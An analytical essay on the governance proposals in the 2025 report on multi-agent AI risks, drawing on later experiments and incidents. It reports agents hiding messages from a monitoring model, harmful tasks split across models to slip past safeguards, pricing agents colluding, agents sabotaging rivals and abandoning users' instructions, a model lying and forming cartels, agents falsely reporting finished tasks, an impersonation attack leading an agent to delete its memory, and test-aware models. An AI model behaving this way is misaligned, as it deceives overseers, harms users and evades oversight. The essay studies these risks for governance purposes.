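# Governance Recommendations in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (Hammond et al., 2025)

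## What does the report say can go wrong when AI agents interact, and why does it call for governance?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is a technical report on the harm AI agents can do by interacting with one another. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting, for example by sending messages or running software, with limited supervision. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Two companies' agents haggling over a price form one, and so do thousands of trading programs in the same market. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published the report in February 2025. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, was the lead author, with 43 co-authors from academia and industry. Alan Chan led the section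 on governance.

The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, the announcement released with the publication, that the work should give researchers a foundation for further study and policymakers a basis for dealing with the risks.

Hammond and colleagues attach several caveats. Listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. The perspective is mainly technical because their expertise is technical, and this matters most for the pages on law and regulation. They set aside risks that a single agent could cause in much the same way. They also leave out almost everything that multi-agent systems might do well, such as spreading the benefits of AI more widely or keeping a service running when one component fails, so a policymaker cannot learn from the report whether a given restriction would do more harm than good. Finally, they wrote that most of the risks had not yet emerged.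 By August 2026, however, the foundation's research strategist, William Anderson, could point to three prominent incidents involving groups of agents, which he did in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### Three failure modes

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by two questions: how far the agents' objectives match, and whether cooperation among the agents is desirable at all.

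Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share the same goal. Two self-driving cars both have reason to let an ambulance through, but if one pulls left and the other pulls right, they may block the road. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes a small experiment on this case, using two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. One copy was trained further on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which the paper takes to require a move to the left. A separate vision model described a two-lane road with an emergency vehicle coming up from behind, and each driving model then chose a manoeuvre. Their choices blocked the emergency vehicle in 2 of 40 simulations without the extra training and in 31 of 40 with it.

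The experiment's design largely explains the jump in the failure rate from 5% to 77.5%. The experimenters trained the models on incompatible rules and gave them no chance to agree on a side first. The models were also old by 2026 standards, and cars on the same road would normally follow the same country's rules. The result shows that two agents can fail together even when each is competent under its own rules, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The untrained pair presumably failed less because two copies of the same model tend to pick the same side. In other settings this uniformity is dangerous, because a fault in the model appears in every copy at once.

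The report uses "conflict" to mean a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap, when some of them could have been better off without making others worse off. Economists would say that the outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. This definition is broader than the everyday one and covers an overfished lake as well as a war. The lake is one of the report's examples. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and the resource collapses if they take too much. Of the 15 models in the study, even the most advanced prevented collapse in only 54% of runs.

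Collusion is unwanted cooperation. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and economists later found that adoption had raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. Nobody needs to instruct such software to fix prices, because a program designed to increase profit through trial and error can learn that undercutting its rival is unprofitable.

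### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues define a risk factor as a mechanism through which any of these failures can arise. They describe seven, and note that the categories overlap and are not exhaustive.

Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something relevant to a joint decision and has an incentive to hide or misstate it, which can prevent a deal that both sides would have liked. Network effects can spread an error from agent to agent, or allow a small change in the connections between agents to alter the whole group's behaviour. In an experiment for the report, GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly, and the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Selection pressures come from training and from developers' and users' choices about which agents to keep, and they can favour traits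 such as aggression or deceptiveness. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops among agents that react to one another, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to a fall that took about $1 trillion off the US stock market in 15 minutes.

Commitment and trust can help or harm, because agents that can bind themselves to a promise can secure mutual gains they would otherwise miss, but can also make credible threats. Emergent agency means that a group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has. It is the most speculative of the seven factors, and the report says there is no known example among advanced agents that poses an obvious risk. Multi-agent security concerns the new methods and targets available to attackers. For instance, someone could split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and give them to different models.

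### Why private actors may do too little

The case for governance starts with the harm that AI agents can cause together even when each one does what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants. Making every agent faithful to its principal would solve a large part of what people usually mean by AI alignment, but it would not prevent this harm. For example, a lake empties sooner when every company fishing it has an agent that maximises the company's catch, even though each agent does what its company asked.

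Hammond and colleagues observe that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, in which everyone gains if all contribute to a remedy, but each would rather leave it to the others. They conclude that private actors will do too little unless they have common protocols for regulating themselves.

The report gives this argument no more than a sentence and no model, so an invented example may help. Ten firms run agents in the same market. Each can pay 3 for a safeguard that gives every firm, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and spends 3, for a gain of 7. If none pays, each gains 0. If only one firm refuses, it gains 9 from the others' safeguards and spends nothing, while the nine that paid gain 6 each.

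Each firm does better by 2 if it refuses to pay, whatever the others do. If k of the other nine firms pay, a firm that also pays ends up with (k + 1) − 3, which is k − 2, and a firm that refuses ends up with k. If all ten firms reason this way, each ends up with 0, although each would have had 7 if all had paid. The same problem arises whenever a safeguard costs more than it returns to the firm that buys it but less than it returns to all firms together, as it does here, where the cost is 3 and the returns are 1 and 10.

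Hammond and colleagues allow one exception, self-regulation. It is fairly large, and the same numbers show where it applies.

A firm that owned four of the ten businesses would gain 4 from each safeguard and pay 3 for it, so it would install them in its own businesses without being required to. Firms may therefore be more likely to adopt safeguards on their own in a market with a few large firms than in one with many small ones.

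Repetition also helps. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each pays for as long as all the others paid the year before. A firm that refuses now gains 9 once and 0 from then on, instead of 7 every year. If it values next year's gain at a fraction d of this year's, staying in the arrangement is worth 7/(1 − d), which is at least 9 whenever d is 2/9 or more. The firm therefore only needs to value next year's money at about 22% of this year's. But this assumes that the others notice a refusal. If they never do, the firm collects 9 a year indefinitely and has no reason to pay. Refusals may well go unnoticed, because it is hard to see from the outside whether a competitor has tested its agents against other companies' agents. The arrangement also has to get started, because a market in which nobody pays, and nobody expects anyone to, is just as stable.

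A third way out is a penalty, which makes paying for the safeguard the better choice if it is above 2. The body that imposes it need not be a government. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe settings in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, such as an online marketplace. In the example, the marketplace operator could make the safeguard a condition of entry. The open internet has no operator, so participants can only adopt common standards voluntarily. Reid and colleagues find gaps there that neither single firms nor voluntary coalitions can close, but they do not recommend policy. They also report, from talks with a selection of companies, that businesses rarely connected agents to one another by design in mid-2026, so voluntary schemes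 have had little chance to work or fail.

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), who are on the foundation's staff, argue in the opinion piece *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* that companies have a clear long-term commercial reason to agree on safety, but that governance lags behind the market's rewards for rapid deployment. This fits the repeated version of the example, in which a firm that is impatient enough (with a low d) takes the 9 and lets the arrangement collapse. However, this is an assertion about firms' patience, and they offer no evidence to measure it.

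The collective action argument also fits the three failure modes unevenly, and it fits conflict best. In miscoordination, the parties share an interest in a remedy, so they may need little more than an agreed convention. In collusion, the firms have already solved their collective action problem at their customers' expense, so self-regulation among petrol stations would not lower the price of petrol. The older argument for public intervention applies there, because the people harmed have no say in the firms' decisions. Hammond and colleagues are therefore right to apply the collective action argument to "many" of the risks rather than all of them.

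### What more capable agents would change

Hammond and colleagues expect better AI to reduce miscoordination. When agents share a goal and can communicate well, one can simply announce what it will do, and the others can adapt because none of them gains by lying. Miscoordination would remain a problem when there is no time to communicate or when communicating takes too many resources, as with the ambulance.

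With conflict and collusion, by contrast, the problem is what the agents are trying to achieve, and greater skill may only help them achieve it. One of the report's examples of conflict is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. People could always have done this, but it took too much effort. For collusion, the report cites experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which models tried to hide messages inside ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model kept watch. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time.

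The evidence is mixed, so "may worsen" seems about right. In the fishery simulations, the most advanced models did best, and the report acknowledges that AI could also settle conflicts by searching for better compromises or checking that the parties keep their agreements. But in experiments Anthropic ran in 2026, agents with conflicting goals escalated to sabotaging one another. Anderson adds that the problem may be hard to train away, because agents that learn to defer to a group may collude more readily, and agents that learn to resist exploitation may become more combative.

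### The seven areas for governance

In Section 4.2, Hammond and colleagues set out seven areas where governance could reduce these risks. They present these areas as possible interventions and subjects for research, and they propose no statutory text. They leave open what any restrictions should contain and where they would be feasible.

1. Research support: governments and other funders could pay for grants, prizes and shared facilities, so that later measures aim at the right mechanisms.
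2. Multi-agent evaluations: developers could test what agents do together as well as alone, with governments helping competitors to coordinate.
3. Documentation: regulators could encourage or require records of how models, datasets and applications depend on one another.
4. Agent infrastructure: companies, with some public support, could build shared systems such as agent identifiers, communication protocols and ways to undo an agent's actions.
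5. Restrictions: regulators could limit certain ways of training or deploying agents, or require automatic halts like those that stop trading when prices move too sharply.
6. Liability: the law could settle who pays when several agents, acting for different principals, contribute to one harm.
7. Societal resilience: governments could look for processes that work only because people are few and slow, and prepare them so that multi-agent systems fail gradually when they fail.

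## How could dangerous interactions be found before agents are widely used?

Research support, multi-agent evaluations and documentation, three of the seven areas in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, are ways to learn about a danger before deciding what to do about it. They depend on one another. A developer can't test for an interaction nobody has thought of, and a regulator who learns of a fault in one model can't tell how far it will spread without knowing who uses the model.

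### Research support

Hammond and colleagues suggest grants, prizes, shared facilities such as public computing power, and bug bounties, which software companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. They also want researchers to work with regulators in finance and cybersecurity, where multi-agent risks are already familiar.

Bug bounties may be the hardest of these to apply to interactions between agents. A company has a reason to pay for reports of flaws in its own software. But if two companies' agents together push up a price while each works as designed, neither company has a bug to fix. A bounty for finding such an interaction would probably need a public or charitable sponsor.

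Grants have moved fastest. Google DeepMind, in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), announced a call for proposals in June worth up to $10 million. Its partners are the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The money is for four kinds of work:

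- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the study of how whole populations of agents behave
- stress tests of the protocols agents use for identity, reputation and commitment
- methods for monitoring agents after release

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for larger ones, over one or two years. Ten of the largest grants would use up the whole sum. Companies can take part but can't lead. One selection criterion is whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely, which is close to the 2025 report's argument for governance. The call names that report as one of three inspirations, but it isn't an independent endorsement, because the foundation published the report and several of the report's authors worked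 at Google DeepMind.

Applications closed on 8 August 2026 and decisions are due in the autumn, so most findings will arrive in 2027 or 2028. ARIA also funds work on secure agreements between agents through a separate programme, Scaling Trust, which has its own *Funded projects* page.

### What a joint test would measure

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. A multi-agent evaluation puts several agents in one environment and scores what happens to the group. Hammond and colleagues want tests of how well agents cooperate, and tests for dangerous abilities that appear only when agents interact, such as collusion or overriding safeguards. They also want open-ended simulations, where experimenters don't decide beforehand what to look for, and studies of how well the tests and simulations match real deployments. Regulators could then use the results as they use tests of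 single models, for example to decide which systems need closer scrutiny under the EU's AI Act.

The report's evidence for testing models together includes a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, in which single models succeeded at one harmful coding task less than 3% of the time and a combination of models succeeded 43% of the time. A strong model with good safeguards can do the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can do the rest. The models are long out of date, so their success rates aren't evidence about current models. But the reasoning still holds, and hackers have since used the same method against Claude, as Anderson notes. A model that refuses a harmful request in testing may therefore still contribute to the harm.

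### Three obstacles

Hammond and colleagues say joint tests are difficult because they have the same weaknesses as tests on single systems, the threat models are unclear, and developers may not want to share what the tests require.

Tests of single systems have well-known weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training, a test may not measure what its designers think it does, and success on a test task may not carry over to real work. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it took a situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how the awareness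 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The problem could be worse in groups, since one agent that recognises a test can tell the others.

Testers need a threat model, an account of who or what would cause a harm and by what steps, because there are far too many combinations of agents to try them all. Twenty different models form 190 pairs and over a million groups of two or more (2²⁰ − 21), before anyone varies the number of copies, their instructions or their tools. To choose well among these, testers need some theory of which groups are dangerous, and this is the strongest reason for funding basic research alongside the tests.

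Commercial sensitivity is an obstacle to testing mainly before release. Once a model is commercially available, outsiders can pay for access and test it alongside its competitors. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) did this with five models from five developers in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*. Before release, two developers who want to know how their next agents will interact must give each other access or trust a third party with both. Hammond and colleagues think governments could help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

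Competition law complicates joint testing, because it limits what rivals may agree on. In September, Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. The companies' talk of antitrust made many people suspect other motives. Having a public body run the tests would reduce some of that suspicion, because the companies would have less need to deal with each other directly.

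### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic ran several joint tests in 2026, mostly on its own Claude models, and described them in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

One was a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods they had each bought at a wholesale price of 10, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, buyers go to the cheapest seller. If n sellers share the market at a price above 10, any one of them can lower its price slightly and take nearly all the sales, multiplying its profit by almost n. In a single-round game, this drives the price down to about 10.

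Repeated rounds change the sellers' incentives, as they did for the ten firms and their safeguards. Suppose that after one seller undercuts, the others drop their prices to 10 permanently. Keeping the price high is then worthwhile for each of n sellers if d, the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit, is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight, so high prices should be harder to sustain in larger groups.

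Anthropic's agents began colluding almost at once when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A ban on private messages between sellers' agents would not have prevented this. Anthropic doesn't say how many games it ran or how far prices rose, so the experiment shows that collusion can arise easily, but not how often it does.

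Another test gave agents a queue of jobs for a system with limited capacity and no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, because an idea that is harmless in one agent can overwhelm a shared system when every copy has it. In a separate project, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

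A third experiment set up a direct conflict, modelled on something Anthropic had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. During the four-hour experiment, copies of every model tested soon mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs.

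Outcomes varied widely between models. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, and 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5, one of the newest, ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This is progress, but some of the truces were problematic. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before making peace. In several, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language was fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its language. An observer who only checked whether the fighting had stopped would count all of these as successes.

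Anthropic also tested whether groups of agents could pool information. Four agents chose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the right choice depended on facts that only individual agents had. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so testing one agent alone would have missed the failure.

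### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when people who share a resource or task each use their own agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in four environments and used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one environment, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get their changes into a shared project before a deadline. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking.

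In each scenario, the researchers compared a single coordinator agent that served everybody with a team of agents, one for each user. By default, they ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message one another. For the budget and the software project, the figures are the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, they measure how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to make way was rebooked.

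| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, one member of the group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

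The causes varied. In the budget environment, many agents did nothing as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a test that recorded only the group's total would have rewarded the behaviour. For joint orders, the problem was often timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message hadn't reached its working context when it ordered.

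Letting agents exchange messages didn't always improve their performance. In the budget environment, teams that couldn't exchange messages did far worse. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, teams without messaging did as well or better with every model but one. Opus 5, for example, succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. These results qualify the 2025 report's expectation that better communication will reduce miscoordination.

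The remedies that worked also varied by task. A team leader helped with the budget. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, above its coordinator's. For joint orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46% for retrying without the rule. On this evidence, a regulator would do better to require testing than to prescribe one design for every system.

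*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found something similar for agents that share a goal. Teams building software or writing consulting proposals paid less attention to safety than single agents did, largely because each member left the checking to someone else. Having agents criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, but a designated safety lead or a published safety specification did. Developers can't assume that the next model will close the gap between teams and single agents, because the gap showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

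### What simulations leave out

These experiments can show that a failure is possible and which changes make it more or less common in the same setting, but not how often it will happen in real use. Experimenters chose the conflicts, and real users may rarely give three agents incompatible orders for one program. Real users would also notice some failures themselves. For example, someone whose appointment vanished would call the clinic.

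The agents were also more alike than they will be in practice. Anthropic's tests mostly used copies of one Claude model, and Paliskara and colleagues report their teams' results separately for each model. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes. This variety should make stampedes like the one for the job queue less severe, but it may make cooperation harder. Cassel and colleagues measured how much consideration models showed one another in seven settings, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro treated members of their own model family better than outsiders. A truce among three copies of Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of how Mythos 5 and a competitor's agent would treat each other.

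The coordinator in *Worse Together* is useful for comparison, but it often isn't a realistic alternative to separate agents. Friends ordering dinner might share an agent, but two companies negotiating a contract wouldn't.

Cost limits what researchers can do about these problems. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of their environments, with 74 scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Testing mixed teams would multiply the number of runs. This is a stronger argument for shared facilities than any in the 2025 report.

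### How far developers test groups now

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In August 2026, Anderson found almost nothing in them about groups of agents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what agents could do together. The only other example Anderson found was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, so OpenAI's and Google's cards included at most that one test.

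Yet joint tests are worth having because they can expose side effects of training, as Vending Bench Arena did. In that test, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic traced this behavior to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, which was supposed to make the model safer around other agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

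Later system cards suggest that most tests still involve a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, begins its summary with weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks and harmful requests. It also raises Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Agents had coordinated in at least two of the incidents disclosed that summer. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That card's material on agents includes tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads. These tests are relevant because another agent's message could carry such an attack, but they don't show how a group of agents will behave.

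Developers can run joint tests, as Anthropic did in its August study, but there is no routine for testing every important model this way before release. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its June funding call that most safety evaluations are done on models in isolation.

Hammond and colleagues hoped government institutes would arrange joint tests between rival developers. So far, institutes have contributed less directly. The UK AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, the free testing software that Paliskara and colleagues used to run their agents. It also discovered by accident that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

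### Documentation

A model card is a short document that describes one model's intended uses, test results and known limits, but not who depends on the model.

Forty services in a city use AI agents, including pharmacies, a taxi company and several clinics. Thirty run on the same model. Eighteen of those chose it themselves, and the other twelve may not know they use it, because they bought software from a supplier that uses it. Each of the thirty is unavailable on 1% of days.

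Suppose thirty services, including pharmacies and clinics, run on the same model and each fails on 1% of days. An average of 0.3 services fail per day whether the faults are independent or all come from the model. If the faults are independent, the chance that all thirty fail on the same day is 0.01³⁰, or practically zero. If they all come from the model, all thirty fail together about once every hundred days. Each company's own record looks the same in both cases, so even with an accurate model card and good records at every company, nobody would see that the pharmacies and clinics will fail together.

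Hammond and colleagues point to "ecosystem graphs", which Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2023. These graphs map the technical and commercial dependencies among datasets, models and applications. In the example, a regulator could trace the dependencies of the forty services and find that thirty rely on one model, including the twelve that go through the supplier. It could then ask the clinics to keep a backup that runs on a different model.

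"Reward reports", which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in the same year, cover agents that keep learning after release. Suppose the pharmacies' ordering agents learn from experience, and each finds that it runs out of stock less often if it orders early whenever the others do. Soon they would all be hoarding, and a model card written at launch would no longer describe their behaviour accurately. A reward report would record what the agents are learning to maximise and how their behaviour has changed, and the operator would have to keep it up to date.

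Neither document would reveal a dangerous interaction without further work. The graph shows where a fault could travel but not whether it would, and a public version might show an attacker which model to target. Companies may also want to keep their suppliers secret, and a graph with half its links missing could make a city look safer than it is. Publishing dependencies is also a collective action problem, so voluntary documentation is likely to have gaps. The 2025 report gives two options, requiring the records or encouraging them, and the likely gaps favour requiring them. A regulator could limit the burden by starting with services whose joint failure would do the most damage, and by keeping the most sensitive links confidential.

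## What shared systems and restrictions does the report propose for agents in use?

Tests before release will miss some dangerous interactions, so the report also proposes shared infrastructure for agents already in use and restrictions on how companies may train, deploy or connect them.

### One purchase between two agents

A hypothetical purchase helps show what each piece of infrastructure adds. A bakery's agent wants to buy two tonnes of flour from a mill's agent, and the two firms have never dealt with each other.

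An agent ID would let the mill's agent recognise the bakery's agent and, in some designs, trace it to the bakery. A permanent ID would also let the bakery's agent build a reputation, which Hammond and colleagues consider essential wherever strangers trade, as in online marketplaces. An ID doesn't show how much the bakery allows its agent to spend, so the mill also needs proof of the agent's authority.

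A communication protocol defines what agents' messages mean. If a bakery's agent orders from a mill's agent, for example, the protocol defines whether "two" means tonnes or sacks, whether a quoted price is a binding offer, and when the offer expires. It can also limit what each agent can access, so that the mill's agent can read the order but not the bakery's accounts.

If the bakery's agent ordered twenty tonnes of flour by mistake, a way to undo the order would return the payment and release the flour. This option would have to expire, perhaps when the lorry leaves, because a mill that could lose any order at any time wouldn't hold stock for it. Some actions can't be undone this way. If the agent had sent the mill a secret recipe, the mill would still know it after the order was cancelled.

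If the order was forged, the mill has lost a delivery, but it can file an incident report explaining how the trick worked so that other mills can guard against it.

Finally, someone who monitors the whole network could notice patterns that neither firm can see, such as 300 bakeries' agents running on the same model and all placing large orders on the same morning. Hammond and colleagues suggest tracking how often agents deal with each other instead of with people, where clusters of agents form, and which agents many others depend on.

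### What firms will build by themselves

Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to supply some of these shared systems. Protocols make agents more useful, so developers can earn money from them. Incident reports and monitoring mostly help other people, and a report may embarrass the firm that files it. Companies may therefore supply too little of both. This is again a collective action problem, and Hammond and colleagues think it could justify government support.

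Protocols did come before official work on agent identity. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, in November 2024, and Google announced Agent2Agent, for messages between agents, in April 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which prioritises agent identity, authorisation and security, in February 2026. By then, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks.

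Governments may also have a role where companies do build shared systems. If every mill accepts orders only through one developer's protocol, the bakery can't switch to a rival's agent, even a better one. Hammond and colleagues therefore favour minimum interoperability standards, which would let different companies' systems work together. They don't mention here that a flaw in a common standard would affect everyone who uses it, much as a fault in a shared model does. That risk is a reason to standardise the format of messages and IDs but let firms write their own software for handling them.

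Monitoring reduces privacy, since whoever watches the flour market learns who buys from whom and at what price. This information could even help agents coordinate prices, which monitoring is meant to detect. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game needed only public listings to match one another's prices. Hammond and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods, including proofs that a company ran the model it claims to have run and calculations on encrypted data, but they say these methods need more development. A simpler compromise would give the monitor only market totals, while each firm kept a tamper-evident log, a record that reveals any later alteration, for investigators to open after an incident. The totals would show the morning rush of orders but not a single forged order.

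### Identity and authority

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can tell who is entitled to give them orders. They gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

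A researcher changed their display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash saw that the researcher's account number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the first attempt. Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access. Discord already gives every account a permanent ID number, but Ash didn't check it the second time. An ID system would be safer if the platform checked the ID and blocked privileged commands from anyone but the owner.

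In another attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added rules. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked. Ash knew who its owner was, so an ID wouldn't have helped, but requiring the owner's digital signature on any standing instruction might have.

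These are single failures that researchers went looking for, so we can't infer from them how often such failures happen, and the agents did resist some other attacks. But the study is also relevant to undoing actions, because several agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. One had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its email program and never properly checked that the secret was gone. The bakery should therefore confirm a cancellation in the mill's records and not rely on its agent's report.

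### Training limits, human control and circuit breakers

Hammond and colleagues are tentative about restrictions. Their first example is that development standards could caution against training methods that reward strategic behaviour and deception among agents. Claude's cartels and threats in the vending-machine simulation support this suggestion, since Anthropic traced them to training of roughly this kind. But training for cooperation can go wrong too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces unauthorised communication among its agents partly to training in which they worked together through an approved tool. OpenAI says that during one training run the overall rate of such communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A standard aimed only at rivalry would have missed this, so it would be better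 to require developers to look for side effects whenever they train agents in groups.

A second kind of restriction preserves people's power to intervene, as researchers have urged for autonomous weapons. This power does little good if people don't use it. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it to be right.

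Circuit breakers avoid this problem because they act automatically. The standard example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. According to a report by US market regulators that year, an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices then began to recover.

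Hammond and colleagues would consider similar rules for other groups of adaptive agents in safety-critical areas. A regulator could require agents to pause, or return to an earlier strategy, when the system crosses some threshold. It could also limit how much and how often agents learn from experience, stagger their updates, or cap the number that interact. Pauses suit markets because a delayed trade is usually harmless. Agents that balance a power grid can't simply stop, so returning to an earlier strategy makes more sense for them.

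Hammond and colleagues also consider limiting agents' power to make binding commitments, because it also makes threats credible. For instance, ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee that payment will restore the victim's files. The report suggests specifying where agents may make binding commitments and of what kind, and designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

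Commitments can conflict with human control, because some are credible only if nobody can intervene. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the leadership was incapacitated, is the extreme case. Ordinary commerce rarely needs commitments this rigid. If the bakery pays a deposit, the mill can rely on the order, and a person at the bakery can still cancel it at a known cost.

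### Collusion and the tick size

The best market evidence on pricing software is still a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2020). They couldn't observe which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. After adoption, margins rose by 9% at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software but didn't change if only one had. This is the strongest sign of collusion, because software that just predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter too.

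One possible remedy for collusion is to change the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move. Hammond and colleagues contradict themselves on how to change it, writing in Section 2.3 that a larger tick can obstruct collusion and in Section 4.2 that a smaller one may reduce the incentive for it. They cite the same paper both times, *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022), and it supports the claim in Section 4.2. In its model of trading programs that learn what prices to offer on an exchange, a large tick obstructed competition, and a smaller one lowered costs for the people who traded with the programs.

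In a simplified market, two sellers have the same costs. The cheaper one gets all the customers, and they split the market if their prices are equal. If both charge k ticks above cost, each earns k/2 ticks per customer in the market. A seller that undercuts the other by one tick earns k − 1, which is more than k/2 only if k is above 2. Prices can therefore get stuck at up to two ticks above cost, which is 20 cents with a 10-cent tick but only 2 cents with a 1-cent tick.

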